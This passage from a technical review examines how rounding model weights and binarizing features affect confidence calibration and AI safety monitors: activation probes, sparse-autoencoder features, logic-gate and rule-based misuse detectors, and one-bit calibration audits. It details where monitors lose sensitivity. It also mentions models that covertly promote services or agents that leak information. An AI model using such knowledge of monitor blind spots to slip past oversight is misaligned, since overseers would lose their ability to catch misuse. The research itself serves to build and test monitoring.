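Using a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, Singh and Sajjad also found that calibration generally changed little at 8 and 4 bits. The direction of the change depended on the model. At 8 bits, calibration consistently improved for Llama-2-7B but changed erratically for Phi-2, whose accuracy at classifying film reviews also fell by 17 percent.

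Rounding can improve calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) studied models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, which is closer to binarization than rounding weights alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nearly 40 percent of 20,160 test runs, and both ECE and accuracy improved in 8.5 percent.

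The effect varied with the training data. Models trained on curated images often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49 percent for models trained on noisier web data. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise dampens overconfidence in the models trained on curated images, but this doesn't fit well with their finding that those models start out underconfident.

An average over many questions could hide a change in which subjects a model is confident about. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 5 and 16 bits. The AUROC of its confidence in each subject was:

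| Subject | 5 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The four subjects are in the same order in both columns. This is only moderate evidence of stability, because two random orders of four subjects would match about 4 percent of the time, and history and geography are practically tied at 16 bits.

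Cacioli also used a measure called the M-ratio, which divides how informative the model's confidence is by how well the model answers the questions. Arts ranked last among the subjects at 5 bits and first at 16. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of zero between the subject rankings at the two precisions, although the published values give −0.2. Much of the shift comes from the divisor, which was small enough to make the ratio unstable. An overseer who used the M-ratio to decide which subjects need extra review could therefore choose different subjects at each precision, even though the usefulness of the confidence scores had changed little.

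### Four bits

The 0.6B model in Khan and colleagues' study showed both kinds of damage at 4 bits. Its accuracy fell by 14 points while its average confidence stayed at 68 percent, so ECE nearly doubled. An overseer with labeled examples could correct this misreporting by lowering the confidence scores. But lowering them can't restore the separation between right and wrong answers, which fell from an AUROC of 0.687 to 0.560.

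One likely reason is that the 4-bit model chose option A in 78 percent of cases, whatever answer option A contained. Averaging over reordered prompts recovered part of the separation, so the model still retained some of the evidence. The 1.7B model lost much less at 4 bits. Its ECE rose by 0.044 and its AUROC fell by 0.027.

Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding, and better methods do less harm. GPTQ, a popular one, rounds the weights one layer at a time, choosing values that keep the layer's output on some sample text close to the original. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues measured its effect on confidence in an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024). Quantizing to 4 bits with GPTQ raised calibration error in most of their tests. On one benchmark, LLaMA-7B's average probability for the correct answer fell from 56.8 to 53.7 percent,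 while its average confidence when it was wrong stayed at about 95 percent.

Lower confidence isn't always a problem, since it can reflect lower accuracy. The largest drops in confidence that Singh and Sajjad measured at 4 bits were 13 and 11 percent for Llama-2-7B on two datasets, 10 percent for Mistral-7B on a third, and 6 percent for Qwen-7B on a fourth. The 13 percent drop was on a test of detecting toxic comments, where the model's accuracy also fell by 14 percent.

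*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison at 4 bits, covering eight models and nine datasets. ECE was worse than in the original model in 58 to 74 percent of the 72 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the rounding method. The Brier score, which also reflects resolution, was worse in 78 to 86 percent. This suggests that rounding often reduces resolution as well as calibration, though these counts don't measure by how much.

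On the six datasets where every question has an answer, the original models were on average 13.5 points more confident when right than when wrong, and rounding narrowed the gap to about 12 points. Rounding may have erased some of the models' evidence about which answers were right, or the evidence may remain while the confidence scores misrepresent it. The second is possible because shrinking all of a model's logits by the same factor narrows the gap without changing the order of its options. AUROC would help to distinguish the two, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure it.

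Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result for 4 bits in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. They rounded Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits, using six methods, and compared them by total size in bits, so an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (32 billion bits) counts as smaller than a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (48 billion). Accuracy rose steadily with total size, but the AUROC of the models' uncertainty, measured by the entropy of their predictions, was highest for medium-sized models at 4 bits.

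This peak doesn't necessarily mean that rounding improves confidence, because larger models get different questions wrong and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Comparing versions of the same model avoids most of this problem. When Ayadi and colleagues added typos, slang and emoji to the questions, several 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B had a higher AUROC than the original, with similar accuracy. Rounding to four bits can do anything from almost no harm to severe harm, depending on the size of the model and the rounding method.

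### Three bits

At 3 bits, both of Khan and colleagues' models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, at 25.4 and 26.6 percent. The 0.6B model's average confidence was still 77 percent, which explains its ECE of 0.514. The 1.7B model had an ECE of 0.351. AUROC was about 0.5 for both, so confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

Recalibration could bring these ECEs close to zero, but only by giving every answer about the same probability, 0.25. The models had lost the ability to answer, so their few right answers were mostly luck. This is a clear case of erasure, but on/off units might instead leave a model's answers intact while removing the difference between a confident answer and a doubtful one.

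### How much recalibration repairs

In two studies, researchers tried to correct the confidence of rounded models with a single number. Yang and colleagues used temperature scaling, fitting one temperature for each combination of model and dataset. On the six datasets with answerable questions, a common 4-bit format raised ECE by 0.015 on average, and the fitted temperature then brought it to 0.050 below that of the original model. This shows that one number can remove more miscalibration than rounding added, although the comparison favors the rounded models because the originals would probably improve with a fitted temperature too.

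Bouguerra and colleagues made a similar correction to their image models. CLIP multiplies the similarity between an image and each description by a learned scale before converting the results into probabilities. If the scale is 100 and the only two descriptions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the scaled difference is 5, which gives 99 percent confidence. If rounding shrinks the difference in similarity from 0.05 to 0.02, confidence falls to 88 percent, and raising the scale to 250 restores it. Bouguerra and colleagues retuned this scale in fully rounded models that had received extra training to adapt to rounding. Those models then had an average ECE of 1.1 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the original models, whose scale was not retuned. Most of the calibration error that remained after the extra training therefore came from how the models converted similarities into confidence,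 which is a reason not to treat a high ECE after rounding as evidence of lost information.

Adjusting the temperature can't change which answer a model ranks first. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to two options. If rounding turns these into 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature can undo the change. If it turns them into 0.45 and 0.55, no temperature can restore the original ranking. More flexible corrections can change the ranking, but in their tests these moved the model further from its original behavior even when accuracy improved.

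*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a system that answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The threshold is set using labeled cases scored by the same rounded model that will answer the questions. Risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10 percent for all three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rounding affected the share of questions they answered more than it affected risk. A new threshold can compensate for confidence scores that are too high or too low, but if the model has become less accurate or its scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well, the system has to decline more questions to stay within the limit.

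Developers can also try to prevent the damage by changing the sample text that GPTQ needs, which is often ordinary web pages or encyclopedia articles. Yang and colleagues instead used examples for which the original model's top two options had nearly equal probabilities. They tested this on a dataset in which the model decides whether a passage answers a question. Rounded models made the same decision as the originals in 74 percent of cases when the sample text came from Wikipedia, 85 percent when three quarters of it consisted of near-tied examples, and 81 percent when all of it did.

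On the six answerable datasets, the recipe matched the original model's answers less often than a 4-bit format that needs no sample text (82 percent against 86). The recipe is designed to preserve the original model's behavior, including any errors in its confidence. Across all nine datasets, ECE was worse than the original's in 62.5 percent of combinations with this recipe and 58.3 percent with Wikipedia text. An overseer who wants accurate probabilities still has to recalibrate.

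### Overconfidence and robustness to rounding

Rounding could also affect calibration indirectly, by influencing which networks developers choose. Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, asked why image classifiers keep most of their accuracy after rounding even though many individual predictions change. As they reduced the weights from 8 to 4 bits, the first predictions to change were mostly low-confidence. Many of these were already wrong, so changing them did little harm to accuracy.

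Yang and colleagues' analysis of language models shows why rounding is more likely to flip a model's answer when the model is uncertain. If two options have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their scores differ by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores differ by about 2.2. Rounding that moves each score by at most 0.5 can change the difference by at most 1, which is enough to flip the first answer but not the second.

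Xia and colleagues argue that overconfidence can make accuracy more robust to rounding. Suppose rounding changes 100 predictions made with 60 percent confidence in each of two networks. Before rounding, 60 of these predictions were right in the calibrated network, but perhaps only 40 in the overconfident one. If half of the wrong predictions change to the right answer, the calibrated network loses 60 right answers and gains 20, for a net loss of 40, while the overconfident one loses 40 and gains 30, for a net loss of 10.

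A developer who compares networks only by their accuracy after rounding might therefore unintentionally favor overconfident ones. *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (2023) restates the 2021 finding as a tendency for better-calibrated models to perform worse after rounding. This claim is stronger than the original evidence supports, because that evidence came from a few networks that differed in design and training data as well as calibration. Xia and colleagues didn't vary overconfidence on its own, and they present the conflict as a possibility.

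Higher confidence alone doesn't protect a network from rounding errors. If a developer triples the weights of the last layer, the network becomes more confident, but the rounding errors in its scores triple too, so the same predictions flip. Whether a prediction flips depends on the margin between the top two scores relative to the rounding error. For the same reason, a developer can keep a robust but overconfident network and correct its confidence afterward with a temperature, as Xia and colleagues note. The selection pressure would matter most for methods that improve calibration during training and for developers who never recalibrate.

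Evidence from language models supports part of the mechanism. Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding shifted confidence most on examples where the original model had been unsure. But when rounding damages a model severely, its confident answers can change too. Khan and colleagues examined the questions on which the original 0.6B model had the widest margins. Reordering the options never changed the original model's answers to these questions, but the 4-bit model's answers differed in 51 percent of pairs of orders. For the 1.7B model, the figure rose from 2 to 17 percent.

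### Probes on a rounded model

An overseer may have trained a probe on the original model and want to keep using it after the developer rounds the weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Duan trained them on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Some updates were forms of rounding. Others used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights:

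| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common 8- and 4-bit formats | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and a similar method | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Rounding barely affected the probes' ability to rank cases, while fine-tuning often damaged it. Duan recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the updated models, so most of the information was still there, but in a form the old probes couldn't use. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that probes hold up better after model updates if they use each case's distances to a shared set of examples instead of its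 raw activations.

Neither study shows that a probe's probabilities stay accurate after an update such as rounding. Duan recorded ECE but reports only AUROC and recall for the updated models, and Bakker and Louizos also used AUROC and recall to evaluate their probes. If rounding raised every score by 0.1, AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.9 would now flag cases that used to score 0.8. An overseer would need labeled cases from the rounded model to detect and correct this shift.

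A small change in AUROC can also come with a large change in how many cases a probe flags. Across all of Duan's updates, the high-stakes probe lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC. But at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless cases, the share of high-stakes cases it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points. This figure covers both rounding and fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. It is also imprecise, because 1 percent of the roughly 150 harmless cases in the test set is only one or two cases.

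Individual features appear more fragile than probes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder to a model before and after rounding and checked whether each feature's activations still correlated closely with their original values. At 6 bits, only 51 percent of the active features in Gemma-2-2B passed this test, even though the model predicted text slightly better in one evaluation. Most of the features that failed were degraded but not badly damaged.

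A probe adds up thousands of activations, so small errors can partly cancel, while a single feature is active only if its own total passes a cutoff. That could explain the difference between the two studies' results, though they also used different models and standards of success. Duan didn't retrain the autoencoder, so the blurring may also be a change in how the model stores information, which a retrained autoencoder could read. For now, an overseer who relies on single features has more reason to recheck them after rounding than one who relies on probes.

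## Monitors built from on/off features

A monitor can turn a model's activations into on/off features without changing the model, so only the overseer's view of the evidence becomes coarser. Quirke and colleagues trained new dictionaries to produce bits, but a monitor can also apply thresholds to previously trained features.

### A decision rule with at most five gates

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, take this approach with public sparse autoencoders for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They build a monitor for one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a message is spam:

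1. They run labeled texts through the model. A feature fires on a token if its value exceeds a threshold that comes with the autoencoder.
2. For each feature, they record three bits, which show whether it fired on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens. With about 16,000 features per layer, each text gets about two million bits.
3. They rank the bits by the difference between how often they are on in the two classes. A bit that is on for 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of other messages scores 0.3. Only the top-ranked bits go forward.
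4. They look for a small circuit of logic gates that predicts the label. Each gate combines two bits into one, using AND, OR or XOR (on when exactly one input is on).

They construct circuits in three ways and choose among the candidates by accuracy on 100 held-out texts. Searching over logical formulas is the most accurate method on average. With a limit of five gates, these circuits used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. A typical rule might be "(promotional offer OR online lending) AND NOT personal greeting".

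The thresholds in the first step separate active features from inactive ones, regardless of what the monitor is meant to detect. The "any token" bit turns on whether a feature is barely active on one token or strongly active on fifty. The "at least two tokens" bit recovers a little of that difference.

### What the bits cost

Spanioli and David tested their circuits on 24 classification tasks. The probes they compared them with read only the last token at layer 20, so the table shows what each monitor could see:

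| Monitor | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on graded features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Weighted sum of up to 256 bits | Layer 20, last token | 79.17% |
| Five-gate circuit | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| Five-gate circuit | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| Five-gate circuit | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

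The headline result, in the last row, is 1.17 points below the probe on graded features. That gap could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better. But when both monitors used the same layer and token, the circuits scored 7.64 points lower.

Most of this larger deficit seems to come from making the rule so small. Replacing graded features with a weighted sum of bits lowered the score by 2.49 points, and replacing that sum with a five-gate circuit lowered it by another 5.15. The first number is only a rough estimate of the loss from binarization, because the two probes also selected their features differently.

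The logic gates themselves account for almost no loss of accuracy. When Spanioli and David gave logistic regression and three other classifiers the same bits each circuit used, their accuracy was between 80.39 and 80.61 percent, compared with 80.49 percent for the circuits.

Other comparisons of bits with graded features have had mixed results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who assembled the tasks that Spanioli and David reused, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that binarizing features did not significantly help their probes. Gallifant and colleagues got good results with the full set of bits, but binarizing only the strongest 20 or 50 features per token could make their classifiers worse. Perhaps thousands of bits are enough to make up for the missing feature strengths, but a few dozen are too few.

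All the GateWatch results, including those in the appendices, are for yes-or-no decisions. Spanioli and David didn't measure calibration, so a small loss in accuracy could hide a large loss of graded evidence.

The average also combines opposite results from two kinds of task. On 13 tasks that depend on which concepts appear in a text, such as detecting spam or clickbait, the circuits beat the probe on graded features by 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that depend on how concepts or sentences relate, such as recognizing a paraphrase, they trailed it by 5.58 points. That deficit makes sense for a rule built from a short list of concepts, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same ones.

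But the circuits' advantage on the first group came from reading more of the model, which a graded probe could also do, rather than from the bits. Their three largest wins were at routing support tickets, detecting sad tweets and recognizing five-star reviews. When restricted to the last token at layer 20, they lost to the graded probe on all three.

### Opposite labels, identical bits

Keeping only a few features can make different cases identical. In an example from Spanioli and David, two prompts with opposite labels have the top eight bits 01010011 and 01010000. If the monitor keeps only the first four bits, both prompts become 0101, and no rule based on those bits can classify both correctly.

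They counted such collisions in the task of detecting sad tweets:

| Bits kept | Texts that share a pattern with the opposite label | Test texts whose pattern appeared in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.08% | not reported |
| 16 | 51.70% | 53.63% |
| 32 | 7.68% | 13.29% |
| 64 | 1.64% | 8.07% |
| 128 | 0.20% | 6.78% |

Some texts in a collision can still be classified correctly. If nine of the ten tweets with a certain pattern are sad, a rule that labels all ten "sad" is right nine times, but the bits can't be used to identify the exception.

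The drop from 95 to 0.2 percent also exaggerates how much evidence the extra bits add. Assigning each tweet 128 random coin flips would eliminate collisions too, because nearly every tweet would have its own pattern, but the bits would carry no information about sadness. With 128 real bits, the roughly 2,500 tweets had 2,289 different patterns. Few test tweets had a pattern that appeared in training, so a monitor couldn't simply look up how often a pattern had gone with sadness. It would need a method that generalizes to new patterns, such as giving each bit a weight.

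Thresholds can also magnify small numerical errors. When Spanioli and David moved their circuits to faster serving software, 14 of 7,014 predictions changed, which they attribute to 16-bit rounding near the feature thresholds. In a circuit with four inputs, one flipped bit can reverse the answer. Small errors matter less to the probes that Duan tested on rounded models.

### Rules over named behaviors

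*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviors that people have named in advance, so no one has to interpret features afterward. It uses 23 behaviors, including "threaten", "build trust", "create content" and "taxation", with example sentences for each written by a language model. It then trains a small recurrent network to estimate, from a model's activations at each token, the probability that each behavior is present.

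The probabilities become bits before any rule sees them. If a behavior's probability crosses its threshold on any token within a chosen window, usually the whole conversation, its presence bit turns on. The rule for phishing is

create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

where "click" and "provide information" mean that the model is telling someone to do those things.

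On Mistral-7B, the rules had an average balanced accuracy of 0.96 over nine kinds of misuse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations left alone. A classifier trained directly on the nine misuse categories, using the same kind of activations, scored 0.92. The rules raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about closely related topics, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group.

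On/off monitors did worse on ordinary conversations, flagging 8.8 percent of one set of general chatbot conversations, compared with 3 percent for the category classifier. In a service with 100,000 such conversations a day, they would raise about 8,800 false alarms, each reported only as "on".

Presence bits can also rank cases in the wrong order. The rule for tax scams requires both "threaten" and "taxation". If both thresholds are 0.5, a conversation with probabilities of 0.51 for both triggers the rule, while one with 0.95 and 0.48 doesn't, although the second may well be more worrying.

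Rozenfeld and colleagues offer an optional soft score for such cases. For a rule that requires *k* behaviors, it is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

*S* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*)^(1/*k*)

The first conversation now scores 0.51 and the second 0.68, so an overseer can review the second one first. The score falls sharply if any required behavior is clearly absent. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 give 0.10.

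The soft score can be higher than the probability that the rule's conditions hold. Three behaviors with probabilities of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but if they are independent, the chance that all three are present is 0.73. Rozenfeld and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve close to 1 for nearly all rules, so the scores rank these test conversations well. The paper doesn't test calibration, and it defines the score only for rules that join conditions with AND alone, while six of its nine rules also contain OR.

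A bit that turns on if a behavior appears anywhere in a conversation also becomes more likely to turn on falsely as the conversation gets longer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* measured this effect with a probe for agents that leak information. At a threshold where about 5 percent of harmless calls raised an alarm, a sizeable share of harmless episodes had at least one, because each episode contains many calls. If false alarms were independent, an episode with 20 calls would have a 64 percent chance of at least one. When the threshold was set so that only 5 percent of harmless *episodes* raised an alarm, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

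### Probes that keep their scores

A graded score lets an overseer choose the false-alarm rate after training. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that reads a large model's activations at every token and outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and is recurrent, so each score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token. It was trained on about a million chunks of conversation, each labeled separately so that the probe could learn where the harm occurs.

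The probe's thresholds were set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless conversations. A language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent of harmful chunks.

The language model gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so conversations could tie, which limited the false-alarm rates an overseer could choose. Suppose 3 percent of harmless conversations score above 80 and another 4 percent score exactly 80. An overseer who can tolerate 5 percent false alarms has to accept a rate of 3 percent, because flagging the tied conversations too would raise it to 7. The problem is more severe for on/off monitors, because a circuit with a single output bit offers only one false-alarm rate, apart from flagging everything or nothing.

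The best threshold can also change from one setting to another. At thresholds meant to give a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the same probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. An overseer of a coding assistant could therefore lower the thresholds to catch more misuse and still keep false alarms within 5 percent. With an on/off monitor, the overseer would have to build a new monitor or go back to the values from before the threshold was applied.

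Alfano and colleagues measure ranking and detection at chosen false-alarm rates, not calibration. They also don't compare the probe with one built from on/off features, so its good performance doesn't show what binarization would lose.

Degree can matter even after a monitor has decided to act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had models solve mathematics problems and then state whether they were confident. A probe estimated the probability that a confident answer was wrong. If this was below 0.5, the model ran normally. Otherwise, the system rescaled the output of certain attention heads by

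1 + (*g* − 1)*p*

where *p* is the probe's probability and *g* is a factor learned for each head.

If *g* is 0.2, the system multiplies the head's output by 0.52 when the probability is 0.6 and by 0.24 when it is 0.95. With only an on/off signal, it would have to apply the same correction in both cases.

On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.219 to 0.092. It changed "yes" to "no" for 63 percent of the wrong answers the model had been confident about, and for 5 percent of the correct ones. The same version helped much less on a Gemma model, where ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.236. Li and colleagues didn't try a fixed correction above the threshold, so we don't know how much of the improvement depended on the graded strength.

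### Five weak signs

Separate thresholds can hide weak signs that add up to strong evidence, as in the earlier example of three monitors. Suppose 1 case in 100 is bad, and five independent signs are each four times as likely to appear in a bad case as in a harmless one. One sign raises the probability of a bad case to about 4 percent, and all five together raise it to 91 percent. But if five monitors each check one sign and report only above 50 percent, they would all stay off even when all five signs are present.

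On/off outputs don't have to fail in this way. Each monitor could report whether its sign is *present* and leave the judgment about harm to a later step. Suppose each sign appears in 40 percent of bad cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. A present sign then multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an absent one multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Anyone who knows these error rates can turn the bits back into a probability:

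| Signs present | Probability that the case is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 91% |

Adding logarithms is convenient in practice. Each present sign contributes ln 4 = 1.39, each absent one contributes ln 0.67 = −0.41, and the starting odds contribute ln(1/99) = −4.60. Signs with different error rates get different weights. A sign that appears in 40 percent of bad cases but only 1 percent of harmless ones would contribute 3.69 when present, more than two of the weaker signs together.

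To see how much evidence the bits recover, suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad, and a reviewer has time to read 100. Suppose also that each sign comes from a threshold on a graded strength, which follows one bell curve in harmless cases and another of the same width in bad ones. The reviewer would find about this many bad cases:

| What the reviewer knows | Bad cases found |
|---|---|
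| Whether one particular sign is present | 4 |
| Whether any of the five is present | 2 |
| Whether at least three are present | 27 |
| How many are present | 28 |
| The graded strengths of all five | 41 |

Counting the signs finds about two thirds of what their graded strengths would. It misses the rest because the on/off bits don't distinguish a sign that barely passed its threshold from one that far exceeded it.

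A single yes-or-no rule ("at least three") does almost as well as the full count in this example because it happens to suit the reviewer's budget. If the reviewer had time for only 13 cases, they would find about 9 bad ones using the count but only 3 or 4 using the rule. Implementing "at least three of five" takes at least six two-input gates, so a five-gate circuit can't do it, though it can easily implement "any of the five", the worst rule in the table.

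The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If all five are the same sign under different names, seeing all of them is no more informative than seeing one, and the probability should stay at 4 percent. A monitor that assumed independence would report 91 percent. Logistic regression can reduce this problem by fitting all the weights together, so that overlapping signs divide the weight between them.

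The share of bad cases also affects the estimate. Spanioli and David trained on samples with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Three signs out of five would imply a 97 percent chance of a bad case in such a sample, but only a 22 percent chance where 1 case in 100 is bad. An overseer can correct for this by changing the starting odds, as long as the signs' error rates stay the same.

Their circuits could easily be adapted to give graded answers. The serving software already stores each five-gate circuit as a table with at most 64 entries, one 0 or 1 for each combination of inputs. Storing a probability in each entry instead would let the monitor rank its alarms. This couldn't recover how strongly each feature was active, but it would give the overseer all the evidence in the on/off values. Estimating probabilities for rare combinations would require more labeled cases or a fitted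 formula.

### What readable rules offer

The main reason to accept these losses is that people can inspect the rule. A circuit with four inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, so an auditor can check the answer for every one. The graded probe in the same comparison used 265 features on average, which nobody could check that way.

But most of this benefit comes from using few inputs. A weighted sum of four bits also has only 16 possible results, so it would be about as easy to check and could still give a graded score. Efficiency is also a weak reason to give up graded scores. The model kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal serving speed with a thousand circuits, and 95 to 96 percent with a thousand simple graded probes when Spanioli and David ran them in the same efficient way.

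Readable rules are also easier to correct. In GAVEL, an overseer can add a condition to a rule without retraining the detector, and each alarm shows which behaviors and tokens triggered it. In one example from Rozenfeld and colleagues, every other monitor they tested flagged a harmless lesson about database queries as an attack. GAVEL's rule stayed off because it triggers only if the model writes a query and the query's syntax is wrong.

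They also wrote a rule for a new kind of misuse, in which a model secretly promotes a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. The rule requires a healthcare topic, signs of deception or promotion, and attempts to build trust. It caught 73 percent of 250 such conversations and flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24 percent and flagged none of the harmless ones.

A readable feature can also expose a shortcut in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a probe that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text and found that its best single feature responded mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended with a period and human ones with a space. An overseer who saw only the feature's AUROC of 0.82 might have thought it detected something about the writing itself.

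In another case, a feature led the researchers to errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature often fired on sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the dataset's label for 25 percent of them.

This casts doubt on one of the GateWatch results. A five-gate circuit matched CoLA's labels 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.7 percent for the probe on graded features. If the three models were right, a perfect judge of grammar would match the labels only about 75 percent of the time, so the circuit may have learned some of the dataset's quirks. Two of its features also suggest this, because their descriptions mention financial performance and legal evidence, which have nothing to do with grammar.

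The descriptions may be wrong, because language models write them automatically. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian topics almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that description would misunderstand the rule, even if they could see every gate.

Such discoveries also don't require on/off features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression on raw activations could reveal both the punctuation shortcut and the errors in CoLA. They see practical advantages in using features, since tools for describing them already exist and several can be examined separately, but graded features offer the same advantages.

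None of these studies tested whether readable rules help the people who oversee a model. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people understand and use their circuits more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluate how well their rules detect misuse, but not whether reviewers make better decisions with them. A direct test would give reviewers the same alarms with a rule, a graded score or both, and count how many harmful cases they find and how many false alarms they dismiss in the same amount of time.

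## Recovering graded confidence from binary outputs

A deterministic on/off unit outputs the same bit every time it is given the same case, so recovering confidence from its bits requires changing something between runs. Researchers have tried changing the threshold, the network's weights and the wording of the question.

### Auditing a hidden score one bit at a time

Many companies that serve language models return only an answer, without its probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outside auditor can still measure such a model's calibration. The auditor takes statements known to be true or false, picks a threshold for each, and learns only whether the model's hidden probability of "true" reaches it.

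To estimate the Brier score, the auditor draws a random threshold *t* between 0 and 1 for each statement. If the statement is true but its hidden score is below *t*, the auditor records 2(1 − *t*). If it is false but its score is at least *t*, the auditor records 2*t*. Otherwise, the auditor records 0. Suppose a true statement has a hidden score of 0.8. A fifth of thresholds are above 0.8, and for those the record averages 0.2, so the expected record is 0.04, which equals (1 − 0.8)², the statement's contribution to the Brier score. The average over many statements is an unbiased estimate, though a single record is nearly useless. With 3,000 statements, the random thresholds add a standard error of at most about 0.01.

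Calibration error is harder to estimate because the auditor needs to know how often statements with similar scores are true. The auditor splits the statements into groups and uses a different threshold for each. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 statements, 500 score at least 0.6, and 400 of those are true. In another group of 1,000, 300 score at least 0.8, and 270 of those are true. By subtraction, about 200 in every 1,000 statements score between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 130 of those are true. That fraction, 0.65, is below the range's midpoint of 0.7, so the model is slightly overconfident there. The auditor multiplies this gap of 0.05 by the range's share of the statements (0.2), which gives 0.01, and adds up the results for all ranges.

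This estimate converges slowly because it subtracts one noisy count from another. Under Plaud and colleagues' error bounds, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many statements, compared with 8 times when the scores are visible. In simulations, the error fell at the slower rate for a perfectly calibrated classifier and faster for miscalibrated ones.

### Tests on four language models

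Some language-model services let users add a constant to a chosen token's logit before the model picks its answer. Users can therefore test whether an answer's probability reaches a given threshold. For example, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so if the model still answers "true" after the user subtracts 2.2 from that answer's logit, the original probability of "true" was at least 0.9.

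Plaud and colleagues checked this on 4,000 queries to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the answers always matched the hidden scores. They then simulated the remaining queries from stored scores. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from a dataset called BoolQ and 56,168 true-or-false statements made from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table compares several estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) with the value calculated from the full scores:

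| Model and dataset | ECE from full scores | Error, one threshold query | Error, stated confidence | Error, one sampled answer | Error, four-query search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.035 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | <0.001 |
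| Gemma 2, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.006 |
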